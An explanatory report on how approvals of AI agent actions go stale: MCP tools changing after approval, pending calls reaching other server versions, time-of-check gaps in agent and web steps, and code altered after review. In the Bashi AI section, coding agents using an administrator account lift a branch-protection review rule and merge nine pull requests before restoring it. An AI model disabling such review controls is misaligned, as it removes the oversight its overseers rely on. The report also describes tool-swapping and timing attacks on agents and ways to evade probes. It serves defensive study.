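According to *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* (2026), the official registry requires each published version to have its own number and doesn't let the publisher alter that version afterward. It also bars open-ended version ranges, and publishers must not change a server's behavior without raising the number. A user can therefore approve version 2.1.0 and refer to the same registry entry later.

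The registry can enforce the rules about its own entries, but it cannot control how a remote server behaves. A server's version number can also differ from the one in its package. The guide mentions a test server that reported version 1.0.0 while its package listed 0.6.25. An approval for "version 1.0.0" of that server would be hard to connect to any particular code.

For a tool that runs on the user's machine, pinning the version stops unwanted updates until the user upgrades, and would have stopped the one to postmark-mcp. When upgrading, the user needs to see what changed, because a new version number shows only that something did. The pin should also cover libraries. In Chen and colleagues' sample, the three tools that changed after reinstallation relied on a software development kit that accepted releases from two major versions of its validation library.

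Kraishan recommends that the registry also store and version tool definitions, and provide machine-readable comparisons between versions. Clients could then show users exactly what changed in a definition. Kraishan also proposes requiring the user's consent again after a move to a new host. If most of the 370 moves were routine, some of these requests would be unnecessary, but users would have to approve an unreviewed host before it received their data. A registry could still record only what publishers submit, so a remote server could send users a definition that differed from the registered one.

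### Testing behavior at the time of use

Chen and colleagues' method, ProbeID, checks a tool's behavior rather than its definition. When someone first admits the tool, ProbeID sends it a range of valid test requests and stores the answers as a reference. Before the agent later uses the tool, ProbeID resends a random selection of those requests, removes details that are expected to vary, such as timestamps, and compares the new answers with the stored ones. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it rejects the tool.

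How likely it is to notice a change depends on how many inputs the change affects. If a fraction *φ* of inputs now gives a different answer, the chance that at least one of *m* independent random tests will reveal it is

1 − (1 − *φ*)^*m*

If a change affects 5% of inputs, 32 tests have about an 81% chance of finding it, and 64 tests have about a 96% chance. Chen and colleagues' results with live tools closely matched the rates predicted by this calculation. The tests have to stay secret, because an operator who knew them could keep returning the old answers to those tests while changing the answers to other inputs.

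The formula assumes that any difference counts, but some tools' answers vary naturally, so the threshold has to allow for that. With the researchers' first thresholds, ProbeID missed a change to one input in twenty on 14 of 22 locally run tools, even when it used every stored test. With sharper thresholds, which the researchers added after seeing those results, it refused every replacement that differed from the original by more than the tool's normal variation.

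The researchers also tried ProbeID in a working agent, on 16 tasks using tools they had in both original and altered versions. Without checks, the altered tools returned wrong values in 93 of the 1,476 calls that the researchers could verify, affecting 15 of the 16 tasks. With checks, this fell to 20 of 1,159 calls, affecting 9 tasks, and ProbeID refused another 102 calls. All the remaining errors came from two tools whose tests never triggered the altered behavior. One tool worked on data that the agent had created earlier but the tests had not, and the other accepted only seven distinct test requests. The agent scored 100% on task success with and without the checks, so a team monitoring only that measure would have missed the wrong values.

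ProbeID can't distinguish an attack from an improvement. In the researchers' tests, its structural comparison rejected every legitimate update that changed a tool's answers. When that happens, someone has to approve a new reference. Live data is especially hard to check because the correct answers keep changing. A check of `get_weather`, for example, would have to ignore the temperatures and compare the rest of the answer, so it would miss a tool that started reporting false temperatures.

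A full set of checks can also require up to 512 calls, which takes minutes with a slow remote tool. Each test runs the tool, so ProbeID needs tools that only read data, or a sandbox for the others. ProbeID also checks only the tool's answers. A postmark-mcp user who tested whether emails arrived would have found that they did, but would not have seen the extra copy. Detecting that kind of change requires controlling the tool's network connections or reviewing its code.

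### What MCP requires now

The current Model Context Protocol standard includes none of these defenses. The revision of July 28, 2026 made cache lifetimes mandatory for tool lists and moved existing change notifications to a subscription that clients now have to request. Neither the changelog nor the specification's page on tools includes a fingerprint for tool definitions or a rule that a changed tool needs a new approval. The tools page recommends, but does not require, letting people refuse a call.

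Model Context Protocol's (2026) announcement of the revision presents cache lifetimes mainly as a way to avoid unnecessary requests. They help a client decide when to fetch a list again, but they aren't tied to what the user approved. An application can follow every caching rule, fetch a changed tool description on time and give it to the model without consulting anyone.

A proposal called SEP-1766 would go further by requiring servers to publish a SHA-256 fingerprint for each tool, according to MCP Hangar, whose developers decided to build support for it before its adoption. On May 1, 2026, they recorded it as open and not part of the specification. It was also missing in late November from the official index of proposals, which listed only accepted and final ones. It had therefore not been adopted by then, but it could have been either still under discussion or dropped.

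Adopting SEP-1766 would mainly give clients, gateways and registries a common fingerprint to exchange for each tool definition. A client can already compute this fingerprint itself, and it would still have to, because a server could change the definition and keep publishing the old fingerprint. The client would detect the change by comparing the fingerprint it computed with that of the definition the user approved.

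In its charter, the Security Interest Group at Model Context Protocol takes up changes to a tool's definition or behavior after approval, and asks whether these are "versioning, re-approval, or security events". If the weather company's rewrite is a versioning event, a new version number may be enough. If it requires re-approval, the assistant has to stop and ask. Treating it as a security event could mean blocking the tool and alerting an administrator, when the company may only have corrected a typo.

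## Approved actions that run after conditions have changed

A single approved action can still run after conditions have changed, though approving it seems safer than approving a tool for repeated use because it runs once and its text is fixed. The action may wait for the user's answer and then wait again before it runs. In that time, the operator can replace the handler, or the facts that made the action sensible can change. An application that only compares the action's text with the approval record will miss both changes, because the text still matches.

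### A default that changes with the version

Suppose Dana's assistant is about to use GitHub's MCP server to create a code repository called `project-x` for her. The server's `create_repository` tool has an optional input called `private`. If a call leaves this input out, version 1.3.0 of the server makes the repository public, while version 1.4.0, published on June 17 (GitHub, 2026), makes it private.

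In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) confirmed the difference by running both versions and recording the requests they produced, without creating real repositories. The difference matters when the server is rolled back after a call is approved. The model reads version 1.4.0's tool definition, in which leaving out `private` means a private repository, so it correctly supplies only a name. Dana approves the call. Before it runs, the operator returns the server to version 1.3.0, which accepts the call as valid and sends GitHub a request for a public repository.

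Microsoft's MCP server for its Azure cloud had a similar change between two test releases. Version 2.0.0-beta.32 added an option for public network access and turned access off by default, whereas beta.31 always left it on. In 30 paired tests, a call without the option requested a closed network on beta.32 and an open one on beta.31. In both products the developers had made the default safer, and the danger came from sending a call written for the safer version to the older one.

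A client could notice these two changes by fetching the tool's definition again. That wouldn't reveal a change in DBHub, a server that gives agents access to databases. The relevant definition is the same in versions 0.22.2 and 0.22.6, but the older version let a call change data in read-only mode, and the newer one refused the same call.

Kim and Kang tested whether a real agent would keep using an outdated call. They made up a tool with an optional recipient and ran it through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the hosted model gpt-5.6-sol. The model left the recipient out because the default was safe. While the call waited for permission, the server changed the default and sent a notice that its tools had changed. Codex left the call unchanged, and all 12 calls held for permission had the changed effect. In six control runs with no harmful change, the calls had the original effect. Two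 runs with stricter rules stopped without any effect.

The researchers chose when the update arrived, so the 12 out of 12 doesn't indicate how often this happens in practice. But an ordinary update could cause the same problem. In another test, they put two old and two new copies of the GitHub server behind a program that distributed calls at random, as an operator might during a gradual upgrade. Whenever a call based on the new definition reached an old copy, that copy requested a public repository.

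### Formation-consistent dispatch

Kim and Kang's remedy, *formation-consistent dispatch*, ties a pending call to the handler whose definition the model read when it wrote the call. For Dana's repository, it would work as follows:

1. When the model writes the call, the host records the call's inputs, the definition the model read, and the exact version and configuration of the handler.
2. The host also records a contract listing the effects the call may have. Here, the call may create one repository named `project-x` in Dana's account, and the repository must be private.
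3. If the operator has already named a possible replacement handler, a program works out what that handler would do with these particular inputs. If every effect fits the contract, the host records the replacement as the call's one permitted successor.
4. When the call is ready to run, a gateway sends it to the original handler if that is still in service. The gateway can use the successor only after the original has retired and no call to it remains unfinished.
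5. Immediately before the effect, a final check confirms that the program about to act is the one the gateway selected.

After the model has written the call, nobody can add another handler to its record. If *A*(*t*) is the set of handlers allowed to run the call at time *t*, and *A*₀ is the set recorded at the start, then for any later time *t*₂ ≥ *t*₁:

*A*(*t*₂) ⊆ *A*(*t*₁) ⊆ *A*₀

The set can shrink if a permission expires or an administrator revokes it, but it can't grow. If someone shows next week that version 1.5.0 is also safe, that version can serve new calls, but Dana's old call would need a new record and, if her employer's policy requires it, a new approval.

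Kim and Kang tested this rule with version 1.5.0 as the successor to version 1.4.0. When the host had recorded the successor at the start, it ran the pending call in all three trials after version 1.4.0 retired. When the same evidence of safety arrived later, the host ran the pending call in none of three trials, although it ran new calls in all three. Version 1.5.0 was safe for the call in both cases, so refusing the pending call prevented no harm in these trials. The refusals matter only if the person's approval covered which handler would run the call. An organization could instead approve any future handler that keeps to the contract, which Kim and Kang accept as a legitimate but broader permission.

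The check in step 3 relies on a *profile*, a description of one tool's code that a person has written and reviewed. It specifies which code structures the checking program can interpret and how a call's inputs lead to effects. For GitHub, the program extracts the default for a missing `private` input from the official source code. It then has to establish that

actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ effects the contract allows

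Software verifies the second relation, but the first depends on the profile being right. "Actual effects" includes only the kinds of effect the profile covers.

### Six pending calls under four policies

The main comparison used six calls that the researchers had formed and approved under version 1.4.0. Three set `private: true`, and three left the input out. The researchers then retired version 1.4.0, offered version 1.3.0 as the replacement, and applied four policies:

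| Policy | Calls with `private: true` that ran | Calls without it that ran | Public repositories requested | Calls needing new approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the exact version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Reject the whole replacement release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Approve the whole replacement release | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |

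Exact pinning was safe, but it sent three calls back for approval even though their effect hadn't changed. Formation-consistent dispatch avoided those three requests and still blocked the calls that would have become public. It halved the number of new approvals only because the researchers used equal numbers of safe and unsafe calls. The reduction in a real deployment would depend on how often a new release changes the meaning of calls already waiting.

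### Costs and limits

On one machine, linking a call to its handler added about 0.03 milliseconds, and the final check added about 0.3 milliseconds. When Kim and Kang spread the system across three cloud machines, it added a median of about 10 milliseconds to calls sent one at a time. With 32 calls in progress, it handled 62.7% as many calls as the unprotected system. These delays would hardly matter for an action waiting for a person, but a busy service would need more machines.

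Writing the profiles is probably the larger burden. Kim and Kang wrote four and applied them to 32 official releases. The profiles worked without changes on 29 releases. The other three, all from DBHub, needed manual review because the developers had moved the relevant code. Kim and Kang chose releases around known changes in four products, so the results can't be used to estimate how often profiles would work for other tools.

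If a profile is wrong, the system could certify an unsafe successor. The operator must also register every setting and outside dependency that could alter a call's meaning, since the system can't detect changes to anything left out. The host, gateway and registry of handlers must be trustworthy, and calls stop if the registry is unavailable. Someone using another company's remote server can't add these protections alone, because that company controls which handler runs.

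Even a perfect match between call and handler leaves the state of the world unchecked, such as whether a meeting slot is still free.

### Facts that change between an agent's steps

Lilienthal and Hong looked for this kind of gap in 66 multi-step tasks and made those tasks into a test set, TOCTOU-Bench. They used it to try three countermeasures on an agent running GPT-4o, now an old model.

One approach had a model rewrite the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. This reduced the number of plans with a gap between the check and the action from 55 to 53. Many of the tasks named specific steps, which left little room to plan differently.

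Another was a monitor that stopped the agent before a risky sequence of tool calls. GPT-4o had decided in advance which pairs of tools were risky, using only the tools' descriptions. The monitor caught 25% of the risky sequences in the test set's reference solutions but only 14% of those in the agent's own plans.

The researchers also combined risky pairs of tools into single tools, so that the agent no longer reasoned between the check and the action. In messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Combining tools works only when nothing has to happen in that gap. If a person must approve the action after seeing the result of the check, the combined tool has to repeat the check after the approval.

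With all three in place, the share of executed task runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If each of the 66 tasks ran once, the number fell from about eight to five, which could be due to chance. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans. A monitor that catches 14% of 55 would flag about eight, or 12% of 66, so the figure may count only the gaps the monitor detected. For these reasons, the fall in vulnerable runs is less well supported than the shorter interval.

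### Web pages that change before the click

Agents that operate websites face the same problem within a single step. The agent looks at a page, takes several seconds to choose an action, and then clicks on a page that may have changed. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites.

The 14 cases covered three kinds of change. An item on the page could move or disappear under a pop-up, a value such as a price could change, or a login code could expire. In one case, the user told the agent to buy a plane ticket if it cost $600 or less. The listed price was $500 when the agent looked but rose to $700 before the agent clicked.

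Seven agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three passed the five cases in which only the layout changed, because they selected an item by its identity in the page's code rather than its position on the screen. They failed the other nine. A stable reference to the "buy" button ensures that the agent presses the right button, but the price beside it may have changed.

The purpose-built pages changed on a schedule meant to expose the gap, so the results show that agents are vulnerable but don't measure how often ordinary browsing goes wrong. Some of the failures on real sites were also mild. In two, the agent only reported a share or Bitcoin price that had changed since it looked.

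Jiang and colleagues' defense records changes to the page from the moment the agent observes it and checks that record just before the agent acts. If the page's text, structure or layout has changed in a way that could affect the action, the defense cancels the action and alerts the user. The researchers added the defense to one of the agents and ran each case ten times. The agent failed at least once in every case without the defense and never failed with it. A written warning to watch for page changes made no measurable difference.

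The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, but a gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click. The researchers' simplified model assumes that the agent's thinking time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 15 seconds, which gives a well-timed page change at most a 2.6% chance (0.13/5) of landing in the gap. In a test of two timing strategies with 1,000 trials each, the change landed there twice with one strategy and three times with the other.

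Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also stop the agent. They measured the time the defense added, but not how often it interrupted the agent needlessly. On a busy news page, the user could receive many alerts about changes unrelated to the task.

Agents that control a whole desktop have a similar delay. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports an average of 6.51 seconds between observing the screen and acting, and proposes checking just before each action whether the screen or the list of open windows has changed. If the agent also has to ask a person, the time they take to answer adds to the delay.

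### Use explicit inputs

An agent can prevent some changes in a call's meaning by writing out the values that matter. Both versions of the GitHub server request a private repository when the call includes `private: true`. Explicit values also let Dana see in the approval box the setting she is agreeing to. The application could fill in the defaults from the tool's definition before showing her the call.

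Explicit inputs don't help if the handler ignores them. Azure's beta.31 had no working option for public network access, so a call that explicitly turned that access off could still produce an open network. Explicit inputs also don't determine which handler runs. When Kim and Kang prompted a model to write safe values explicitly, nine of the 16 completed calls still reached a different version from the one whose definition the model had read.

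### Let pending approvals expire

A pending action needs one time limit for the person to answer and another for the system to act on an approval. *Right to History* (2026), a design for recording and controlling agents, treats a request that times out as a refusal. If the person approves in time, the system runs its permission checks on the action again, because the agent's permissions may have changed during the wait.

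*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called EffectMatch that gives each approval an expiry date, limits it to a single use and ties it to the current state of the task. In the paper's example, an application approves marking invoice 4711 as paid, and the vendor then goes on a blocklist. EffectMatch rejects the old approval even though it hasn't expired and the requested update is the same.

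EffectMatch marks the approval as used in one indivisible step before the action can have any effect. If two programs try to pay the invoice, only one can use the approval. If that program then crashes, the approval stays used. The system may have to ask the person again, but this avoids paying twice.

### Check the relevant facts just before acting

A recheck that is too broad can block safe actions. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans to release a data snapshot because the snapshot passed validation. An audit note and a failed validation both raise the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes the release unsafe.

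One study compared different checks on 16 database operations. Across 1,600 harmless changes, checking that the record's version hadn't changed blocked 80% of the actions. Checking only the facts that the action depended on, such as whether validation had passed, blocked none. Neither check let an unsafe action through when the software's list of conditions was complete.

In five more cases, the list was incomplete and the check of facts missed the problem. In one, an agent read an approval that then expired before the agent used it to grant a role. The check confirmed that the approval existed but not that it was still valid. An expiry date only works if the software checks it when the action takes effect.

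Version checks failed in a different way when the software relied on the model to report which version it had seen. Some models wrote the wrong version number, and if it matched the new version, the check passed. This let through unsafe changes in 4.9% of decisions, compared with none when the software kept the number itself.

The message an agent receives after a block also affects whether it retries the unsafe action. When Zheng and colleagues told small open models only that the version had changed and gave them a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models did so after 48.2% of blocks. When the message gave the failed condition and its current value, the retry rate fell to 1.6%.

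### Join the check to the action

The check should be part of the action where the service allows it. For example, a database can accept an instruction to release the snapshot only if validation still shows "passed", testing the condition and making the change in a single operation. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change into the gap between a separate check and the action, 45.5% of the actions were unsafe, the same as with no check at all. With ordinary timing, the separate check let through at most 0.2%. A separate check therefore helps a lot when changes arrive at random, but offers little protection against someone who can choose when the change happens.

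Browsers don't yet offer a general way to check that conditions still hold at the moment an agent's click takes effect. Jiang and colleagues propose letting an agent send a click together with a condition, such as the identity of the button, so that the browser acts only if that condition is met. They also propose briefly freezing the relevant part of the page.

An operation that combines a check with an action can still miss a change elsewhere in the same database. In another of Zheng and colleagues' tests, a program could delete a file only if no other record referred to it. The deletion included that check but still went ahead in all 100 trials in which another program was adding a reference at the same moment. Making both programs take the same lock first prevented every unsafe deletion and added about 0.2 milliseconds. This required changing the program that added the references, which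 a user of an outside service usually can't do.

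## Code changed after review

Code can also change after approval, since a pull request may stay open for hours or days before it is merged. This drift should be easier to detect than a change to a tool or model, because the team has all of the code and the hosting platform records which commit the reviewer approved. Software can compare that commit with the one about to be merged.

### From approval to merge

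A reviewer reads a *diff*, the lines that a pull request adds and removes. The platform computes it by comparing the *head*, the latest commit on the author's branch, with the *merge base*, the last commit that branch shares with the target branch (usually the project's main branch). The merge then combines the head with whatever the target branch contains by that time.

The simplest way for the merged code to differ from the reviewed code is a new commit after the review. The author may push one to fix something the reviewer pointed out, and anyone else with write access to the branch can push one too.

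The main branch can also change after approval. If a colleague merges another pull request first, the result combines two changes that nobody has read together. For example, the colleague may have changed a function that the approved code calls. The approval still looks current because the approved diff is the same.

The merge base can change too. If one pull request builds on another and contains its commits, merging the earlier one makes those commits part of main, which moves the merge base forward and shrinks the later pull request's diff. The merge base also moves when the author brings the branch up to date with main.

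If two changes touch the same lines, Git, the program most teams use to track versions of their code, reports a conflict. Someone then has to write a combined version, which may contain lines from neither original. A person who can push directly to main could also merge by hand on their own computer and add something that was in neither branch.

Programs also push commits after approval. A formatting bot may tidy the code, or a coding agent may respond to a late review comment. If the author has turned on automatic merging, the platform merges the changed code once it meets the project's requirements, and no person has to look at it again.

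### GitHub's controls

GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, leaves most of these gaps open by default. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, administrators can require approving reviews before anyone merges into a branch. They can then turn on either or both of two rules for changes made after review.

Under one rule for dismissing stale approvals, GitHub saves the state of the diff when the reviewer approves it. If the diff later changes, GitHub dismisses the approval and blocks the merge until someone approves again. The documentation's examples of possible triggers are a new push, a click on the "Update branch" button, and the merge of a related pull request.

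Under the other rule, someone other than the person who made the last push must approve it. Earlier approvals stay in force, so a late fix to a pull request that requires three reviewers needs one new approval instead of three, but the other two reviewers may never have seen the final code. GitHub describes the rule as a compromise for complex pull requests, and considers dismissal safer for teams worried about someone slipping unapproved content into an approved pull request.

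In June 2023, GitHub closed three gaps in what counted as approved:

- Users had been able to add unreviewed changes to a protected branch by making the merge commit themselves. If either rule is on, GitHub now rejects a hand-made merge unless its contents exactly match the merge GitHub would have produced.
- A change of merge base after a review now makes the approval stale, although GitHub keeps the approval in most cases where the change introduces nothing new.
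- An approval now counts only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it. GitHub had previously pooled approvals from separate pull requests if they had the same head commit and the same target branch.

The first change also affects merge conflicts. GitHub can't create its own merge while a conflict remains, so the author has to resolve it on the pull request's branch, and the resolution counts as a new push.

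By default, a branch's protection rules don't apply to administrators. Dismissing approvals after a change can also become more burdensome because, when a project requires automated tests to pass, GitHub by default requires the branch to be up to date with main. Each merge into main can then force developers to update their other open pull requests, which may lose their approvals as a result. A *merge queue* avoids this by testing each pull request together with the latest main branch and the changes ahead of it in the queue, so developers don't have to update their branches.

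### Where the controls did not apply

The rules cover only the branches a team has chosen to protect. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) studied 786 pull requests merged at Bashi AI, a fintech startup where Manji is the technical lead. At least 657 involved coding agents, as identified by explicit markers or inference. On October 14, 2026, agents had prepared a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each built on the branch of the one below. An engineer approved all eight. An agent then merged the upper seven into the branches below them in 58 seconds.

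Each merge changed the head of the next pull request down, so six of the seven were merged on approvals for earlier commits. Their tests started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. GitHub allowed this because the six targeted unprotected working branches. The bottom pull request targeted main, where the rule applied, so GitHub dismissed the old approval and the engineer approved the combined code before the agent merged it. All the tests passed. The team had intended to review only the combined change at the end, so this broke no rule, but the history contains six merges that look approved even though their final versions were not.

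Bashi AI's agents could also change the controls, because they worked through Manji's GitHub account, which had administrator rights. In late September, one agent extended the review rule to administrators, and about an hour later another lifted it. Agents merged nine pull requests before restoring it. The rule stayed on from October 3, and all 263 merges into main from then on, excluding those from dependency bots, had an approval for the exact commit merged.

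### GitLab and Gerrit

GitLab, a rival platform, instead removes existing approvals by default when someone adds changes, according to its *Merge request approval settings*. A project can turn this off or remove only the approvals of people responsible for the files that changed. The approval settings are available only in GitLab's paid tiers.

GitLab also used to remove approvals after routine updates. *Smarter approval resets in merge requests*, a GitLab proposal to relax the rule, lists merging main into the branch and rebasing as events that forced a new approval even when nothing functional had changed. *Rebasing* replays the branch's commits on top of a newer version of main, which gives them new identifiers. GitLab now computes a *patch ID*, an identifier derived from the diff, before and after each push. If the two IDs match, GitLab can keep the approval after a rebase.

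Rebasing can also weaken GitLab's optional rule that bars people who added commits to a merge request from approving it. If a colleague rebases the branch, the rewritten history lists the colleague as the committer, so the person who wrote the code may be able to approve it.

Gerrit, a code review tool, gives teams finer control. Each upload of a change creates a new *patch set*, and reviewers vote on it from −2 to +2. A copy condition, described in Gerrit's *Review Labels*, determines which votes carry over to the next patch set. By default, a code-review vote carries over after a *trivial rebase*, in which the commit message and the diff, including the unchanged lines around each edit, stay the same and there are no conflicts.

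In its usual setup, Gerrit keeps a "verified" vote, which records test results, after an edit to the commit message but not after a rebase. It keeps a code-review vote after a trivial rebase but not after an edit to the message. Dropping the test result after a rebase makes sense because tests run the approved change together with the rest of the code, which the rebase changes. The reviewer's vote is mostly about the diff, so dropping it over a reworded message is stricter than some teams need, and Gerrit has another condition that lets them keep it.

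Teams can also loosen the rule too far. One condition keeps votes whenever the new patch set changes the same list of files, so an author could completely rewrite an approved file and keep the approval. Objections last longer than approvals because a −2 blocks the change across all later patch sets until the reviewer withdraws it. *Migrate label configs to copy conditions*, a configuration change from the nginx web server project, copies votes if nothing changed or the rebase was trivial, and always copies the lowest vote.

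### A typo and a moving main branch

Suppose Tomas, a developer at the weather company, writes one commit that adds hourly forecasts. Lena approves it at 10:00. At 10:20, Tomas pushes a second commit that fixes a typo in a comment. At 11:00, a colleague merges an unrelated change into main, and Tomas rebases his branch onto the new version without conflicts.

Git's `range-diff` command can compare the branch Lena approved with the one Tomas now wants to merge. The output would look like this:

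```text
1:  4c1d2e7 = 1:  9f03ab6 Add hourly forecasts
-:  ------- > 2:  e75b810 Fix typo in comment
```

The equals sign means the first commit makes the same change as before, even though the rebase gave it a new identifier. The second line shows a commit added after Lena approved, so she needs to read only that one.

The table shows what happens to her approval under three policies, assuming that she renews it whenever it lapses:

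| Event | Dismissal on any push | Comparison of the diffs | No dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas fixes the typo | Lapses | Lapses | Survives |
| Main moves, but Tomas leaves his branch alone | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Tomas rebases without conflicts | Lapses | Survives | Survives |
| Approvals Lena gives in total | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With diff comparison, Lena doesn't need to approve a third time, but she still needs to approve a second time because even a typo fix changes the diff. If Tomas had pushed the correction and the rebase together, Lena would have given two approvals under either of the first two policies. If approvals were never dismissed, her original approval would have covered the second commit whatever it contained.

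Graphite's *dismiss-stale-approvals* (2024), an add-on for GitHub, automates the middle policy by running `range-diff` and dismissing approvals only if the diff has changed. According to Git's manual, the command's output is meant for people and may change between versions, so a program that reads it could break. The command also ignores merge commits by default. If Tomas had merged main into his branch and resolved a conflict in the merge commit, the default comparison would have left out his resolution. The `--remerge-diff` option includes it, showing only what differs from the merge Git would have made by itself.

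None of the three policies detects a change in the code's behavior when the diff stays the same. If the colleague's change had altered a function that Tomas's code calls, the diffs would still have matched and Lena's approval would have stood. Tests on the combined code are more likely to find that problem.

### The complaint about another review round

On the chat site of osquery, an open-source monitoring tool, one reviewer proposed turning off GitHub's automatic dismissal of approvals when code changes. The reviewer often approved a colleague's pull request with a few minor suggestions, but when the colleague applied them, GitHub dismissed the approval and blocked the merge. The reviewer trusted the colleague and was happy to merge the code either way.

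That argument covers a colleague who ignores the suggestions, but not one who pushes other changes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) points out in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* that if new changes don't dismiss earlier approvals, buggy code can reach main unreviewed, or an attacker can add dangerous code just before the merge. The attacker could be the colleague or someone who has taken over the colleague's account, who would benefit from the same trust. Even so, OpenSSF rates the missing setting as low severity, which suggests that a small team of people who know each other could reasonably leave it off.

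Other teams prefer to have software enforce their existing rules. In 2018, Martin Pitt turned on dismissal for Cockpit, a server administration tool, and told the project's mailing list that this formalized a rule its developers had already agreed to.

Approving code with suggestions is riskier when the reviewer considers the suggestions essential. An engineer at Bashi AI approved two pull requests written by agents on condition that someone first fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both pull requests were merged without the fix, so code that should have changed after approval didn't. Manji concludes that conditions belong in a request for changes, which blocks the merge.

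### How often code changes after approval

*Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examined 185,317 reviews from before coding agents were common, in four projects that used the review tool Phabricator. Developers updated their code after acceptance in 16% of reviews at FreeBSD, 19% at Blender, 22% at LLVM and 46% at Mozilla. In a sample that the researchers read, most updates were developers improving their own code or resolving merge conflicts. Reviewers asked for further changes after acceptance in only 1% to 4% of cases, so developers apparently made most of the updates without a formal request.

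These projects left a long gap between acceptance and merge in which code could change. The gap's median share of total review time ranged from 29% at Blender to 63% at FreeBSD. In Phabricator, someone had to start the merge by hand. Most of the Gerrit projects in the study merged accepted code within minutes, which left little time for drift. It also left less time to reconsider, and Kudrjavets and colleagues suspect that Gerrit reviewers were more careful for that reason.

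For code written with agents, the closest measurement comes from Bashi AI. In the last 2.7 weeks of the study, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests, or 25.3%:

| What changed the head | Dismissed approvals |
|---|---|
| A rebase or other rewriting of the branch | 51 |
| A merge of main into the branch | 29 |
| New commits on top of the approved one | 26 |

Reviewers approved 83 of the 84 pull requests again before the merge. Someone approved the other, an emergency release, five hours after it. Only about a quarter of the dismissals clearly followed new work, but a rewritten branch can contain new work too. Manji doesn't report how many diffs stayed the same, so it's unclear how many of the new approvals a comparison of diffs would have made unnecessary. One engineer described approving an unchanged diff again as "close to zero effort", so the extra approvals add little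 work but also provide little evidence that anyone checked the code.

Nobody appears to have measured how often coding agents push commits after approval across a large number of projects. Bashi AI is one company with three engineers, and its counts don't separate commits by agents from commits by people. A related study, *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), looked for later pull requests that corrected code from 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents in popular open-source projects. In the same projects over the same period, the odds of such a correction within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for people's. The absolute difference was small, 3.7% against 2.3%, and the study doesn't show whether any of the faulty code was added after approval.

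Many of these pull requests may have had no approval for later commits to make stale. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which found that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues found in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) that people typically merged pull requests from Codex and Cursor with little interaction, while those from Copilot and Devin more often went through a reviewer. Late commits matter most for Copilot and Devin, because a reviewer's comments prompt the agent to push more commits.

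### Code approved under a movable tag

A team can review every line of its own code and still run code that someone else changed after the review. Many GitHub projects automate their tests and releases with *actions*, small programs that other people publish. A project's configuration file refers to an action by its name and usually a *tag*, a label such as `v45` that the publisher attaches to a commit. The reviewer sees the tag when approving the file, but the publisher can later move the tag to a different commit.

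In March 2025, an attacker used this to change tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files changed in a pull request. More than 23,000 repositories used the action, according to *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025), an investigation by Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker had obtained a credential that allowed changes to the action's repository. The attacker then pointed every tag from `v1` to `v45.0.7` at a single malicious commit (GCVE, 2025). Projects that used those tags ran code that wrote their passwords and access keys into their logs, even though their own configuration files had not changed.

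The attacker labeled the malicious commit as the work of Renovate, a bot that updates dependencies, and added it to a genuine Renovate pull request. The repository was set to merge that pull request automatically, so the commit reached the action's main code. A rule requiring a person to approve the latest push would have stopped the merge, as long as it also applied to the stolen credential, but it wouldn't have stopped the attacker from moving the tags.

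The security company StepSecurity detected the attack on March 14. GitHub removed the action on March 15 and restored it later that day, once the malicious commit was gone from all tags and branches, SecurityWeek reported. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) urged organizations to replace any exposed keys and move to a repaired version of the action. CISA also added this flaw, but not the Cursor one, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

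### Pinned commits and immutable releases

TAG Security's *tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromise* says the malicious code spread silently because users relied on movable tags instead of commit identifiers. Git computes a commit's identifier by hashing its contents and history, so a project whose configuration file names the full identifier keeps running the same commit even if the tags move. A project that had pinned an earlier commit of tj-actions/changed-files would have kept running the old code.

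A pin covers the action's own code, but not necessarily everything that code fetches. The attacker had reached tj-actions/changed-files by first moving a tag on another action, reviewdog/action-setup. A second action depended on reviewdog/action-setup, and the automation for tj-actions/changed-files used that second action. Someone who pins an action therefore also needs to check how that action refers to the actions it uses.

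The person choosing the commit should confirm that it belongs to the project, because GitHub can display a commit from someone's copy of a repository under the original project's address. GitHub shows a warning when a commit isn't on any of the project's branches. Pinned commits also miss later security fixes, so many teams let a bot propose updates. If the team merges those updates automatically, the publisher again decides what code runs.

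Publishers can make tags more reliable. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes rules that stop anyone without special permission from moving or deleting chosen tags. GitHub also introduced *immutable releases* in 2025, which prevent a published release's tag from moving and its attached files from changing. A user can then approve a readable version number without relying on the publisher not to move it. A label like `v45` can't be immutable if the publisher moves it to each new minor release, so users who want a fixed version have to specify the full version number.

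### What the SLSA source track requires

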